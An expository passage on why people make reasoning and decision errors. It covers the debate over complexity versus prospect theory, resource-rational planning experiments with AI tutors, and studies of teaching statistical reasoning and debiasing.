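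Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that of 100 people, 55 value a mirror correctly, 34 value it too highly and 11 too low. The median is right because the person in the middle made no mistake, but the average is too high. The median shows that most people who understood the task could value a mirror, and the average shows that those who got it wrong tended to err in the same direction. But random answers would also lean that way, so the average can't show that people used a systematic rule.

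Part of the disagreement is over words. When someone finds a question tiring and gives a rough answer, Oprea calls this a response to complexity and Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Their substantive disagreement is about whether people were as confused in the simpler experiments on which prospect theory rests. The figures of 3% and 21% suggest that they weren't. Oprea says in *Reply to Data Colada* that he never meant to reject prospect theory as a description of what people do, only to offer evidence about what it describes.

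Experiments in which people choose between two options avoid the problem of random answers, because people who answer at random split evenly between the options, but the results of these experiments conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose in nearly the same way with lotteries and mirrors. Simonsohn describes one by George Wu in which people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but treated unlikely and likely mirrors alike.

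*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, with more than 4,000 participants, supports Oprea's critics on the main point. In its risky tasks, people chose between, say, $25 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In its riskless tasks, they chose between $25 and 0.8 × $30, both for certain. For each task they also filled in a table of what they thought each option would pay and how likely each payment was, which showed who had understood. In the risky tasks, people chose the sure amount 74% of the time, although someone who cared only about the average payoff would have done so half the time. The corresponding preference was much weaker in the riskless tasks once the researchers excluded people who mistook them for gambles. In the risky tasks, people who filled in the tables correctly chose the sure amount more often than those who didn't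 (75% against 67%), so misunderstanding was not the reason for their caution.

These results weaken the claim that caution about small gambles is a mistake. They are less relevant to Oprea's patterns of gains and losses, because Bernheim and colleagues tested only attitudes to small gains and one related effect. Bernheim and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the people who had understood the riskless tasks still picked the smaller of two certain payments. So complexity causes errors even in people who understand what they are being offered, but it is doubtful that these errors follow the pattern prospect theory predicts.

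### Answers that don't move enough

*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) summarises a large body of experiments in which complicated options led people to make more mistakes, act more cautiously, avoid choosing, or prefer something simpler. Complicated options also led to behavioural attenuation, the economists' term for when people's answers change less than they should as the facts change. For example, if a chance of winning $25 rises from 10% to 90%, its average payoff rises by $20. Someone whose valuation rises only from $7 to $17 has responded half as much as they should.

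Attenuation could link errors that seem to have little in common. Oprea describes work by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who asked people how sure they were of their own answers and found that those who were less sure reacted less to changes in probabilities, forecasts and the strength of evidence. A person who doesn't know how to work out an answer may settle near some middling value and move only a little from it when the details of the question change. Oprea also cites a study by Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger in which people responded less to changes in tax rates when the tax rules were more complicated.

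This looks like good evidence for the limit account, since people who know that their calculations are unreliable have reason not to trust them much. But the connection with uncertainty is less regular than it first seemed. Bernheim and colleagues found that people with low confidence reacted too little to changes in the riskless tasks, as expected, but reacted more than others in the risky ones. When the researchers asked people why they were unsure, many said that the gamble might not pay off or that they liked both options about equally, neither of which is a sign of poor reasoning.

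Complexity may also come from uncertainty itself. Oprea describes an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa, in which people bid for something of unknown value and often bid too much because they didn't think through the different possibilities. When the value was certain but the arithmetic was equivalent, the share who overbid was 20 percentage points lower. So people find it harder to consider several possibilities than to combine several known facts. This resembles the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, which people get wrong because they don't consider both possibilities for Anne. The cause could be a limit on how many imagined situations people can keep separate, or a habit of not imagining them unless the question makes them do it.

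### Which explanation fits which error

No single explanation fits all of these errors. Limited attention best explains mistakes on problems like the one about the whales, where people have to put aside what they believe. Success on these problems follows ability more closely than success on any other task Stanovich and West tried, and people reason worse while doing a second task. A reluctance to check explains at least part of the bat-and-ball error, because people do better when they have something to gain.

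Base-rate errors look more like the result of a missing concept or a misleading format. Paying people didn't help when the problem used percentages, and in two studies abler people did no better or even worse. Counts, diagrams and practice do help. Errors on the abstract card task have mixed causes. Abler people do better on it, which points to limited capacity, but money doesn't help and a familiar setting helps a great deal, which suggests that most people don't think of the right approach unless something reminds them of it.

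Other errors remain unexplained. Overconfidence and the belief that others share one's opinions have little or no link with ability, and Burgoyne and colleagues report the same of the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side. A shortage of memory or attention is therefore an unlikely cause. A faulty rule hasn't been shown to be the cause either, because these experiments don't establish which rule people follow or which better one they could learn. The tests of ability, stakes and complexity share this problem, because they compare people's answers with the ideal answer without establishing the best that someone with an ordinary memory and a few minutes could have done.

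## Planning experiments that test both explanations at once

Psychologists including Frederick Callaway, Griffiths and Lieder have designed a planning game for which a computer can work out the best strategy under a given penalty on thinking. They compare people's planning with that strategy, then try to teach it to them.

If people already do as well as the best strategy the researchers' model allows, the time and effort that thinking takes explain their mistakes, and there is no better strategy to teach them. If they do worse at first but catch up after training, they must have had enough capacity all along and either used a faulty rule or lacked a good one. If they still do worse after training, the researchers may have left a limit out of their model, or the training may have been poor.

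### A spider's web with hidden rewards

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues had people guide a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves. The spider can set off in three directions, and each path forks before the last move, which makes six routes over 12 locations. Every location holds a gain or a loss in play money. In the best-known version these are $2 or $4 at the first step, $4 or $8 at the second, and $24 or $48 at the third, with gains and losses equally likely. The amounts are hidden, but players can click on any location to reveal its amount for $1. When they have seen enough, they move the spider and collect whatever lies on its route.

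A click stands for thinking about one possible future, and the fee stands for the effort. The researchers can therefore see which futures a person considered, in what order, and when they stopped. The large amounts come at the end because many real decisions also have their larger rewards later. Someone who puts off writing a paper to watch videos, for example, gets a small reward now and gives up a bigger one later.

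Players who move without clicking earn $0 on average. Suppose they check one final location and then move. Half the time it holds a gain, which averages $36, and they go there. Otherwise they go somewhere else and can expect $0. The check is therefore worth ½ × $36 = $18 before the fee. The same calculation works for the other steps:

| Location checked | Possible gain or loss | Value of the check | After the $1 fee |
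|---|---|---|---|
| First step | $2 or $4 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Second step | $4 or $8 | $3 | $2 |
| Final step | $24 or $48 | $18 | $17 |

Someone who checks all three first steps and takes the best one pays $3 for an average gain of about $2.63, which is slightly worse than moving at random. Someone who checks three final locations also pays $3 and gains about $34.88. The two players think equally hard, so the difference in their gains comes entirely from where they look.

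If the player finds a loss, checking another final location is again worth $17. After a gain of $24, another check helps only if it turns up $48, so it is worth ¼ × $24 − $1 = $5. After a gain of $48, the player should stop, because no other final location can hold more and the possible losses earlier on the route are too small to make it a bad choice. The chance that at least one of the six final locations holds $48 is about 82%. If none does and two routes tie, the player should check their second steps before their first steps, because more money is at stake there.

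### Choosing what to think about

The computer finds the best strategy by treating planning as a series of decisions about what to think about next. Researchers call this model a metalevel Markov decision process. In this model, a belief consists of the amounts the player has revealed so far and the possibilities for the rest. A computation is a click, which costs $1 and replaces one set of possibilities with a known amount. The player can also stop clicking and take the route with the highest expected total. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next click or stopping, given any possible belief. The best strategy has the highest average winnings after fees, which reflects the same trade-off that resource-rational theorists use to score any heuristic.

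The value of clicking on c when the player's belief is b is

Q(b, c) = −$1 + E[value of the best next action, given the new belief]

where E is the average over what the click might reveal. The computer starts with the beliefs in which every amount is known, so that stopping is all that remains to do. It then works back to beliefs with one hidden amount, then two, and so on. Each of the 12 locations can be hidden or show one of four amounts, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible beliefs. Nobody could do this calculation in their head, but the strategy that comes out is to check the ends first and stop at $48. A rule can be very hard to discover and easy to use.

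The full calculation also shows that clicking on a first step is a serious mistake only if the player stops there. The figures of $17 and $0.50 assume that the player moves immediately after the click. A player who goes on to check the ends has wasted at most $1.

Computer searches for good ways to choose between bets use the same method. One such search, reported in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, found two rules that psychologists already knew: take-the-best, and adding up all the information after weighting each piece by its importance.

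### How well people plan on their own

In their first experiment, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used a web in which every location held a gain or loss of $5 or $10, so no step mattered more than another. The 51 people in the analysis averaged 6.54 points per problem, about 70% of the 9.33 that the best strategy earned. In 98.6% of problems they took the best route given the amounts they had revealed, so they lost points by checking the wrong places or stopping at the wrong time.

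About 45% of participants' decisions about what to check, or whether to stop, differed from the best one. Most of these differences were small, and people still got about 87% of the value available from checking. Most errors were clicks on the wrong location. People stopped too early more than four times as often as they stopped too late. They also tended to check locations in the order the spider would reach them, although this had no advantage. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to imagine acting in a distant situation than in the present one. If so, the model leaves out a real source of mental effort.

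In a second experiment, people played on either the web with the largest amounts at the end or a reversed web with the largest amounts at the first step. When the largest amounts were at the end, 95% of first clicks were on a final location, compared with 0.3% on the reversed web. So people adapted to the problem, as resource-rational theorists expect, but on both webs they earned about 80% of the best strategy's score at the same fee.

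The instructions told these players how the amounts varied, and they first practised with the amounts in view. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 69 people they recruited, for never clicking during practice or for failing a quiz on the rules. An unscreened sample with less preparation would probably have done worse.

### A tutor for the way people decide

Training can help to show whether the shortfall comes from a faulty rule or from some unmodelled limit. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a program that lets people practise the game and corrects how they decide. After every click, and when the player moves the spider, the program compares what they did with the best thing they could have done, given what they knew. If they could have done better, it highlights the locations they should have checked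 and makes them wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Players wait 42 seconds if they move the spider without a single click, but only about three seconds for a needless check, which wastes at most $1.

In the first test, 151 participants practised on 10 problems and then solved 20 without feedback. During practice, some used the tutor, some got no feedback, and others got feedback only on their moves, such as being told that they should have gone left. A score of 0 matches choosing routes at random, and 100 matches the best strategy.

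| Practice | Average score | Problems begun by checking a final location |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 77.0 | 66.1% |
| Feedback on moves | 73.5 | 64.5% |
| Tutor | 94.4 | 97.7% |

Feedback on moves didn't help, probably because each web has new amounts, so knowing that going left was correct last time is no use. The tutor helped because it showed people where to look. Callaway and colleagues could attribute the whole improvement to people checking a final location first, and they conclude that people decided better without having to think harder.

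This is a very clear case of a faulty or missing heuristic. The tutored players had the same memory and attention as everyone else, and ten practice problems brought them close to the best possible score. Tutoring also overcame the habit of looking at nearby locations first, so in this game the habit can't reflect a firm limit. But not everybody needed the lesson. Scores clustered near the top and bottom, so the average of 77 combines people who found a good strategy unaided with people who didn't.

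In a later experiment, Callaway and colleagues tested which part of the tutor's feedback mattered. People who had to wait after mistakes and saw what they should have done scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people without feedback. People who only had to wait scored 77.7 and people who only saw the correction scored 71.8, neither reliably different from no feedback. So showing people the better click wasn't enough, perhaps because they paid attention to the correction only when they had something to lose by ignoring it.

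### Carrying the strategy elsewhere

Callaway and colleagues tested some people on a harder game to see whether the tutor's training carried over. In this game, people planned a flight of five steps and each check cost $3, but the large amounts were still at the end. People trained on the spider's web with the tutor scored 74.6, compared with 57.5 for those who had practised without feedback. In another experiment, people came back for the harder game at least 24 hours after training, and those who had used the tutor scored 81.2, compared with 57.6 for those who hadn't. About a sixth of participants didn't return, with a similar share in each group.

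People found it harder to use the strategy when the task looked different. In one experiment they planned a road trip that had to end in a city with an airport, and looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search box. Prices varied much more in the airport cities, so it was again best to check those first. Tutored people scored 52.2 and people who had practised without feedback scored 43.9. The tutored group checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of trips, compared with 39% for the group without feedback. Yet nearly all the tutored people had been checking the ends first on the web a few minutes earlier. Callaway and colleagues think transfer in real life would be weaker still, because doing both tasks in one session made it easier to see that they were related.

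In a further experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a game where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the rule but not when it applies, the kind of mismatch that concerns Gigerenzer. Callaway and colleagues say this problem needs solving before such tutors go into real use.

When there was no simple pattern to exploit, people learned only part of the best strategy. On a web with equally large amounts at every step, that strategy is complicated, with changing rules about where to look and when to stop. Tutored people scored 77.2, compared with 59.0 for those who practised without feedback, but their strategy resembled the best one on only 16.8% of problems (0.6% without feedback). They may have lacked the capacity to use the rest of it, or ten practice problems may have been too few.

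### Sixty airports and unreliable information

In the spider's web, one click reveals exactly what a location holds. Thinking about the future rarely gives such a definite answer. Someone who imagines their bus journey may picture a different delay each time. Heindrich and colleagues built this uncertainty into a game with 60 airports. Each check gave only a noisy estimate of an airport's value, and people could check the same airport again to improve the estimate.

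Since a player can repeat checks without limit, the computer can no longer work out the exact best strategy, so the researchers used an approximation similar to the calculation for the first click above. For each possible check, the algorithm multiplies the probability that the result will change the planned route by how much better the new route would be, then subtracts the cost. It picks the check with the highest value, or stops when no check is worth its cost.

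The study recruited 330 people and excluded 37. Some trained with a tutor that taught the algorithm's strategy on networks that grew from 8 airports to 16, 30 and then 60. The tutor offered only a few checks at each point, so beginners didn't have to pick the right one out of dozens. Others practised on the same networks without a tutor, or with a sham tutor that gave random feedback. Everyone then solved ten problems without help.

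| Group | Median score | Learned to plan from the destination back |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 11.46 | 16.1% |
| Sham tutor | 14.11 | 43.1% |
| Real tutor | 22.67 | 71.4% |

The algorithm's median score was 22.70 on the problems that the untutored people solved, so they scored about half of what was possible. On the problems that the tutored people solved, the algorithm's median was 22.41, slightly below their own. The untutored people started by checking the nearest airports in 64% of problems, the same mistake as checking the first steps of the web.

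The match with the algorithm is less impressive than it looks, because each check lowered the score by only about 0.05 points. Someone who made 20 unnecessary checks lost about one point out of 22. The most common mistake among tutored people was checking possible destinations too often, which hardly affected their scores. They chose the same check as the algorithm only about a third of the time. Heindrich and colleagues also mention that the tutor taught an early version of the strategy, which scored 5.61 points less in simulations than a later one. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to look in roughly the right places, but not that they can plan as well as possible.

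Both groups did badly at deciding when to check the same airport again. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely their repeated checks matched the algorithm's, the tutored group averaged 0.18 and the untutored group 0.08. The median in both groups was 0.

### Choosing a project

Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, based their next game on a real decision in which an Iranian financial institution had to choose between five projects. Six experts had rated each project from 1 to 5 on six criteria. In the game, people could pay for up to five ratings before choosing. The fee was small because the researchers assumed an expert charges about $5,000 and $10 million is at stake.

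The computer found a strategy that takes only a few steps:

1. Ask the most reliable expert to rate one project on the most important criterion, which was how ready the organisation was to carry it out.
2. If the rating is below 5, ask the same expert about another project.
3. If it is 5, ask the next most reliable expert about the same project.
4. If the second expert also says 5, choose that project. Otherwise go back to the first expert and ask about another one.

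Heindrich and Lieder trained and tested 301 people. A score of 0 means asking for ratings at random, and each unit is one standard deviation of the participants' scores. People who practised without a tutor averaged −0.02, no better than asking at random. Those with the tutor averaged 0.33, and the algorithm averaged 1.17. The tutor therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between people without a tutor and the algorithm, far less than with the spider or the airports.

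People picked up some parts of the strategy better than others. In the tutored group, 73% first turned to one of the most reliable experts, compared with 43% of the untutored group, and 64% first asked about the most important criterion, compared with 43%. Both groups were equally good at moving on after a disappointing rating. Asking for a second opinion was the hardest part. Tutored people did this in 11% of test problems and untutored people in 7%.

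In both this game and the airport game, people failed to see when one piece of unreliable information needed confirming. Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers made a similar mistake by trusting small samples too much, though nobody has tested whether the cause is the same.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because asking one more expert takes no more memory or arithmetic than asking the first. Heindrich and Lieder call the strategy relatively easy to understand and carry out. The tutor is a more likely cause. It corrected one request at a time, and its chances to teach people to seek a second opinion came only when an expert gave the top rating, which may not have happened often in ten practice problems. No group read the four steps above before the test. Until someone tries that, the remaining gap can't count as evidence of a cognitive limit.

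### Learning without a tutor

If people can learn these strategies so quickly, why don't they work them out for themselves? In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, He and Lieder (2024) designed a web whose best strategy nobody would already know. In one direction, the first location held a gain, and the two ends beyond it held +50 and −50 points. The task deducted 1 point for checking a first location and 30 for checking an end. Checking one end is worth the 30 points, though a deduction that large would put most people off. A person who has found the right direction and guesses between the two ends earns 0 on average. If they check one end, they know where the 50 points are and come out 20 ahead. Checking the other end as well would lose them another 30 points and tell them nothing new.

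Of the 349 people, 0.79% used this strategy in the first problem and 28.57% used it after 120 problems. Practice helped some people discover the strategy, but more than two thirds never settled on it, even though the instructions included the score the best strategy could reach. Half of the participants finished all 120 problems in less than 23 minutes, so they may not have reflected much.

He and Lieder (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* to find out why some people learned and others didn't. About 9% seemed to ask themselves after each click what they would earn if they stopped now. They averaged 0.43 clicks per problem, compared with 1.70 for the rest and about 1.67 for the best strategy, and they earned less. People whose behaviour suggested that they found the effort more or less unpleasant than others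 did, or that they rewarded themselves for useful discoveries, planned more and scored higher on average. He and Lieder inferred these mechanisms by fitting models to clicks, and none of the models learned as quickly as people did, so the explanation is incomplete.

People can also learn a good strategy from others. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of eight people played a game where players did better if they accepted an early loss. Some groups could learn from machine players that had found this strategy, and later groups learned from earlier ones. In the first generation, groups with machines among their teachers earned an estimated 405 more points than all-human groups. Their successors in the fourth generation, who had no direct contact with the machines, were still ahead by about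 229 points. People could evidently use the strategy and pass it on, though the all-human groups mostly did not find it.

### What the clicks leave out

All these experiments treat a click as a thought, but people may think about a location without clicking on it, or click without thinking. Callaway and colleagues admit that players may have planned in ways that nobody could observe or correct. In *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) designed a task in which a person's gaze shows which future they are considering, without any clicks or fees.

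A more serious objection is that the games reduce how much players have to remember and calculate. Once someone has revealed an amount, it stays on the screen. In the airport game, the computer even combined all the noisy results into one running estimate, because the task would otherwise have been unmanageable. Someone planning a career has to remember what they have already considered and combine it themselves. So when tutored people do as well as the algorithm, this shows that they had enough capacity for a game that required little memory. It is much weaker evidence that they have enough for decisions that require a lot.

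The objection matters less for some strategies than for others. A player who checks the ends of the web until one holds $48 needs to remember only the best location so far, which a person with a poor memory can do. A poor memory would interfere more with the more complicated strategy for the web without a pattern. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds a memory limit to the model, so that the planner can remember only a few revealed amounts and any others become unknown again. The purpose is to find webs in which a player's clicks would show how much they can remember and how far ahead they look.

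The games are also small and the payments tiny. In the first tutor experiment, $5 of play money was worth one cent, so the tutored group's lead of 17.4 points over people without feedback came to less than 30 cents over the 20 test problems. Some people may not have thought it worth the trouble. But players gained nothing by rushing, since anyone who spent less than seven seconds on a problem had to wait out the rest of the time. The tutored group also kept to the better strategy in the test, for the same small payment, after the penalties had stopped. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, notes that most research on human planning has used far simpler tasks than those in artificial intelligence, and recommends chess and similar games as a next step. Lieder is an author of all three tutor studies, so independent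 groups still need to repeat them.

The best strategy is best only for the fee the experimenter has set. If the thinking involved in each click bothers a person more than losing $1 would, they may be right to stop early, even though the computer counts this as a mistake. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tübingen, Felso extended the model to include things people dislike about planning, such as looking far into the future, and found that it then explained their planning better than simpler models did. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be sensible responses to burdens the researchers hadn't counted.

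In the spider's web, though, the excuse holds only if the cost of thinking is very large. Checking one final location is worth $18 before any fee, and checking a first step is worth $1.50. Someone who checks a first step and then moves is making a mistake unless thinking about the end costs them at least $16.50 more than thinking about the beginning.

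## Teaching better strategies

The planning tutors taught people a strategy for one kind of game, but people often didn't see that it would also help in a task that looked different. A more ambitious hope is that people can learn a general rule and use it wherever it applies. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* traces this hope to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic made even dull people quicker at other things. Twentieth-century psychologists rejected the idea, on evidence that *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* calls rather scant. In the 1980s Nisbett and his colleagues tested it again with rules from statistics.

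### Gumballs and baseball

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample tends to be a better guide to the group it comes from. In one experiment, 347 adults and high-school students from New Jersey took part. Some read a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. The share of blue gumballs in a sample of n typically differs from the urn's by

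√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

which is about 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. Other people studied three everyday problems worked out with the rule, and others did both, which took about 25 minutes. The rest read a one-sentence statement of the rule or got no training.

Everyone then answered questions about everyday situations. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer points out that a few minutes of play is a very small sample.

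| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One sentence | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The single sentence made no reliable difference, so the longer training must have done more than remind people of something they already knew. People used statistics in 75% of answers about obviously random events, 48% of answers about things like sports results, and 33% of answers about personal judgments, such as which college someone would like. Training raised all three percentages by similar amounts. In a second experiment, with 166 students, people who studied examples from only one of these areas improved as much in the other two as in the one they had studied.

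When people did think to use statistics, they used it about equally well whatever the subject. Their main difficulty seems to be noticing that a statistical rule applies, which would also explain why people who know the conjunction rule still get the Linda problem wrong.

A little training might also make people complain that every sample is too small. Fong and colleagues tested this with seven problems in which the sample was large enough. Training made no difference on four of them. On the other three, trained people wrongly called the sample too small about 16% of the time, compared with about 10% for untrained people.

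These experiments were an easy test. People answered the questions straight after the lesson, the test booklet told the trained groups that the law of large numbers might help, and Fong and colleagues chose problems that some people can solve without training. So they ran a harder test with 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. An interviewer phoned a random half of them in the first week of term and the other half in the last week, and said she was surveying opinions about sport.

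One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The best new player of the year was probably both good and lucky, and luck usually doesn't repeat. The share of students who gave this kind of explanation rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. On a question about unusually high batting averages early in the season, the share rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, about the best tie-break for the stronger squash player and a study of athletes' marriages.

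This is good evidence that teaching can change how people think when nothing reminds them of the lesson. But most of the students still missed the point about the rookie. They were also still taking the course when the interviewer called, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Longer training seems to do more. Lehman and colleagues found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning.

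### Costs already paid

Economists teach a different set of general rules, including ignoring sunk costs (money or time that a person can't get back) and counting opportunity costs (the value of what they could do instead). Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, studied people with extensive training in such rules, and also gave brief training to randomly chosen people who had none. In both groups, training affected how people reasoned and what they said they did. Random assignment makes it likely that the brief training caused the change in the second group, but people who have just learned that finishing a bad meal is irrational may be less willing to admit that they do it.

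In *Do you think like an economist?*, Nisbett (2015) offers a shortcut for everyday decisions. Someone who has paid for a basketball ticket but no longer feels like going should imagine they hadn't bought it and ask whether they would buy one now. If not, they should stay home.

Asking whether you would buy the ticket now is an easy shortcut to remember, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the ticket cost $50, the game is worth $20 to this person, and an evening at home is worth $5. They wouldn't buy the ticket now, so by the shortcut they should stay home. But the $50 is gone either way, and going is worth $15 more to them than staying in. It is better to ask whether they would go if a friend gave them the ticket.

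### One session against several biases

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tried to reduce six biases with a single lesson. The US intelligence agencies' research office funded the work because these biases can distort analysts' judgment. People in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video, which described three biases and suggested ways to avoid them, or played a computer game for about an hour. In the game, the player searched for a missing neighbour and made judgments that tend to bring out the same three biases. At the end of each level, the player found out how biased their judgments had been and practised on new problems.

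The first experiment covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks), the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and not their situation, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. The second covered anchoring, reliance on representativeness, and the assumption that others think and feel as one does. These are the average reductions in people's bias scores:

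| Lesson | Straight afterwards | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

Morewedge and colleagues report improvements of between 0.66 and 1.75 standard deviations, which psychologists count as medium to large. But the experiments had no untrained group, and everyone took similar tests three times. In the study by Pighin and colleagues, people got much better at problems about medical tests just by doing more of them, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. The game worked better right after training in both experiments, but by the end of the second its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

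The game taught people to avoid three of the six kinds of confirmation bias on the test, and they improved about as much on the other three. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the lesson carried over to new problems, but we would also expect this result if people were getting used to the test.

People who watched the video learned to recognise and name the biases better than people who played the game, but those who played the game showed less bias. Being able to name a bias evidently isn't enough to avoid it, and practice with feedback seems to matter more.

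### An unannounced test

In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), graduate students at the business school HEC Paris played the game from the first experiment. In a separate course, they decided whether a motor-racing team should compete despite the risk of an expensive engine failure. The exercise was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game.

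The students had two graphs plotted by temperature, one of races in which the engine failed and one of races in which it didn't. The graph of failures alone shows no clear pattern. Only someone who compared the two would see that the engine was almost certain to fail on a day as cold as the race day. A student who already favoured racing might look only at the first graph.

Among the 182 students who had already played the game, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the 108 who hadn't. Those who had played did so an average of 18 days earlier. The published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, reports that they were 19% less likely to race.

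The groups weren't random, because students chose their own sessions. Those who had played the game scored slightly higher on a short test of problems like the bat and ball, so they may already have been more careful thinkers. But the difference remained when Sellier and colleagues allowed for these scores and for the students' grades. It was even larger among the 50 students who signed up to play within a day of the exercise. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 86% of those who hadn't. Students with sessions so close together probably differed little in other ways.

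The trained students may have learned only to be more cautious. Racing was the wrong choice, so caution alone would have produced the same result, and the trained students were also less confident in their answers. Sellier and colleagues' analysis of the students' written explanations is some evidence against this, since it suggests that they did better because they were less one-sided in looking for support. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that, because the trained students chose better, the result answers the worry that training makes people abandon useful rules of thumb. But testing that would require a case in which the option people favour at first is the right one. The article acknowledges that this is a single field experiment, and Morewedge helped make the game, so a test by other researchers would be especially useful.

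Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from real events. In a four-year competition sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers estimated the chances of political events. Some first took a lesson in probability, lasting less than an hour, on topics such as looking up how often similar events have happened. The researchers scored people by the squared difference between their forecasts and what happened, so lower scores were better. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that occurred scored (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and someone who gave it 50% scored 0.25. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better than those of a comparison group. The gain was modest, but nobody had designed the events to suit the lesson.

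### The ideal calculation and a simpler rule

Teachers of decision-making can teach what an ideal reasoner would do, or a simpler method that ordinary people can use. The ideal method is harder to use than it may seem in class. To choose a house this way, a buyer would list everything that could happen with each house, estimate how likely and how good each outcome is, multiply the two, and add up the results for each house. With ten houses and five uncertain features that could each turn out in three ways, there are 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 outcomes. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, call the demands of such principles unrealistically high for all but trivial problems. Teaching the principles can still be useful, as the statistics course shows, but students who understand them may be unable to carry them out when it matters.

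For example, people can learn to apply Bayes' rule by putting percentages into the formula, or by turning them into counts of people, which makes the formula unnecessary. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared the two methods in computer lessons that took less than two hours. People who learned to use counts did better straight afterwards and kept more of their skill over the following weeks. Those who learned the formula applied it to new problems just as well, so the formula's weakness was that people forgot it.

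Such lessons do more than rewording a question, which may not help everyone. When Kaplan and Du tried to reproduce laboratory results on a probability problem with students in a statistics class, changing the format had no effect.

In 2014 Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar also reported a randomised trial with owners of very small firms in the Dominican Republic. Some owners took a standard accounting course, while others learned rules of thumb, such as keeping shop and household money in separate drawers. The rules of thumb improved the firms' financial practices and revenues. Among owners with weaker skills, they helped significantly more than the accounting course.

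This result supports both sides of the dispute over why people decide badly. The owners could do better with a rule they hadn't been using, as Meliorists would expect. But the fuller method helped less, probably because it was more demanding for people with little time or training, as those who blame cognitive limits would expect. Cognitive limits may therefore determine what to teach, even where they don't rule out teaching.

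### Written instructions from a computer

A computer can sometimes find a rule simple enough for people to follow. Becker and colleagues, including Lieder, started from the spider's web with its large amounts at the end. One program worked out the best strategy, another described it as a set of logical conditions, and a third turned those conditions into plain English instructions.

An earlier version produced only a flowchart. Users had to think of a possible next step and then answer the chart's questions to find out whether to take it. Instructions give the next step directly, so users don't have to think of steps that the chart would reject. Becker and colleagues compared the two with 42 people who had to click on coloured locations as the flowchart or the instructions directed. With instructions, 85% of clicks followed the strategy, compared with 69% with the flowchart, and people took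 21 seconds instead of 32. The test measured only how well people followed directions, since they didn't know that the locations had any value.

In the main experiment, 109 people made their own choices, and about half saw the computer's advice at the top of the screen. In one task they chose the cheapest of three mortgages, after looking up at most three of the nine interest rates. Each mortgage had one rate for the first year, another for the next five years, and a third for the last 25 years. A typical set of rates looked like this:

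| Mortgage | First year | Next five years | Last 25 years | Average over 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Constant | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Falling | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The average weights each rate by the number of years it applies and does not account for the borrower gradually repaying the loan. The low first-year rate makes the most expensive mortgage look attractive. People advised to look at the long-term rates first chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without the advice. Picking at random would have been right a third of the time.

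In the other task, people planned the road trip that had to end in a city with an airport. The advice raised their average score from 237 to 276 points. People who had trained on the spider's web mostly failed to apply its strategy to this trip. The computer's advice described the strategy in terms of hotels and airports, so people did not have to notice that the two tasks were alike.

The advice works only where the computer's model of the decision is right. A borrower who expects to sell the house in three years, for example, should give little weight to the interest rate for the last 25 years of the mortgage. The program's users have to specify what matters, because the program has no other way to get this information.

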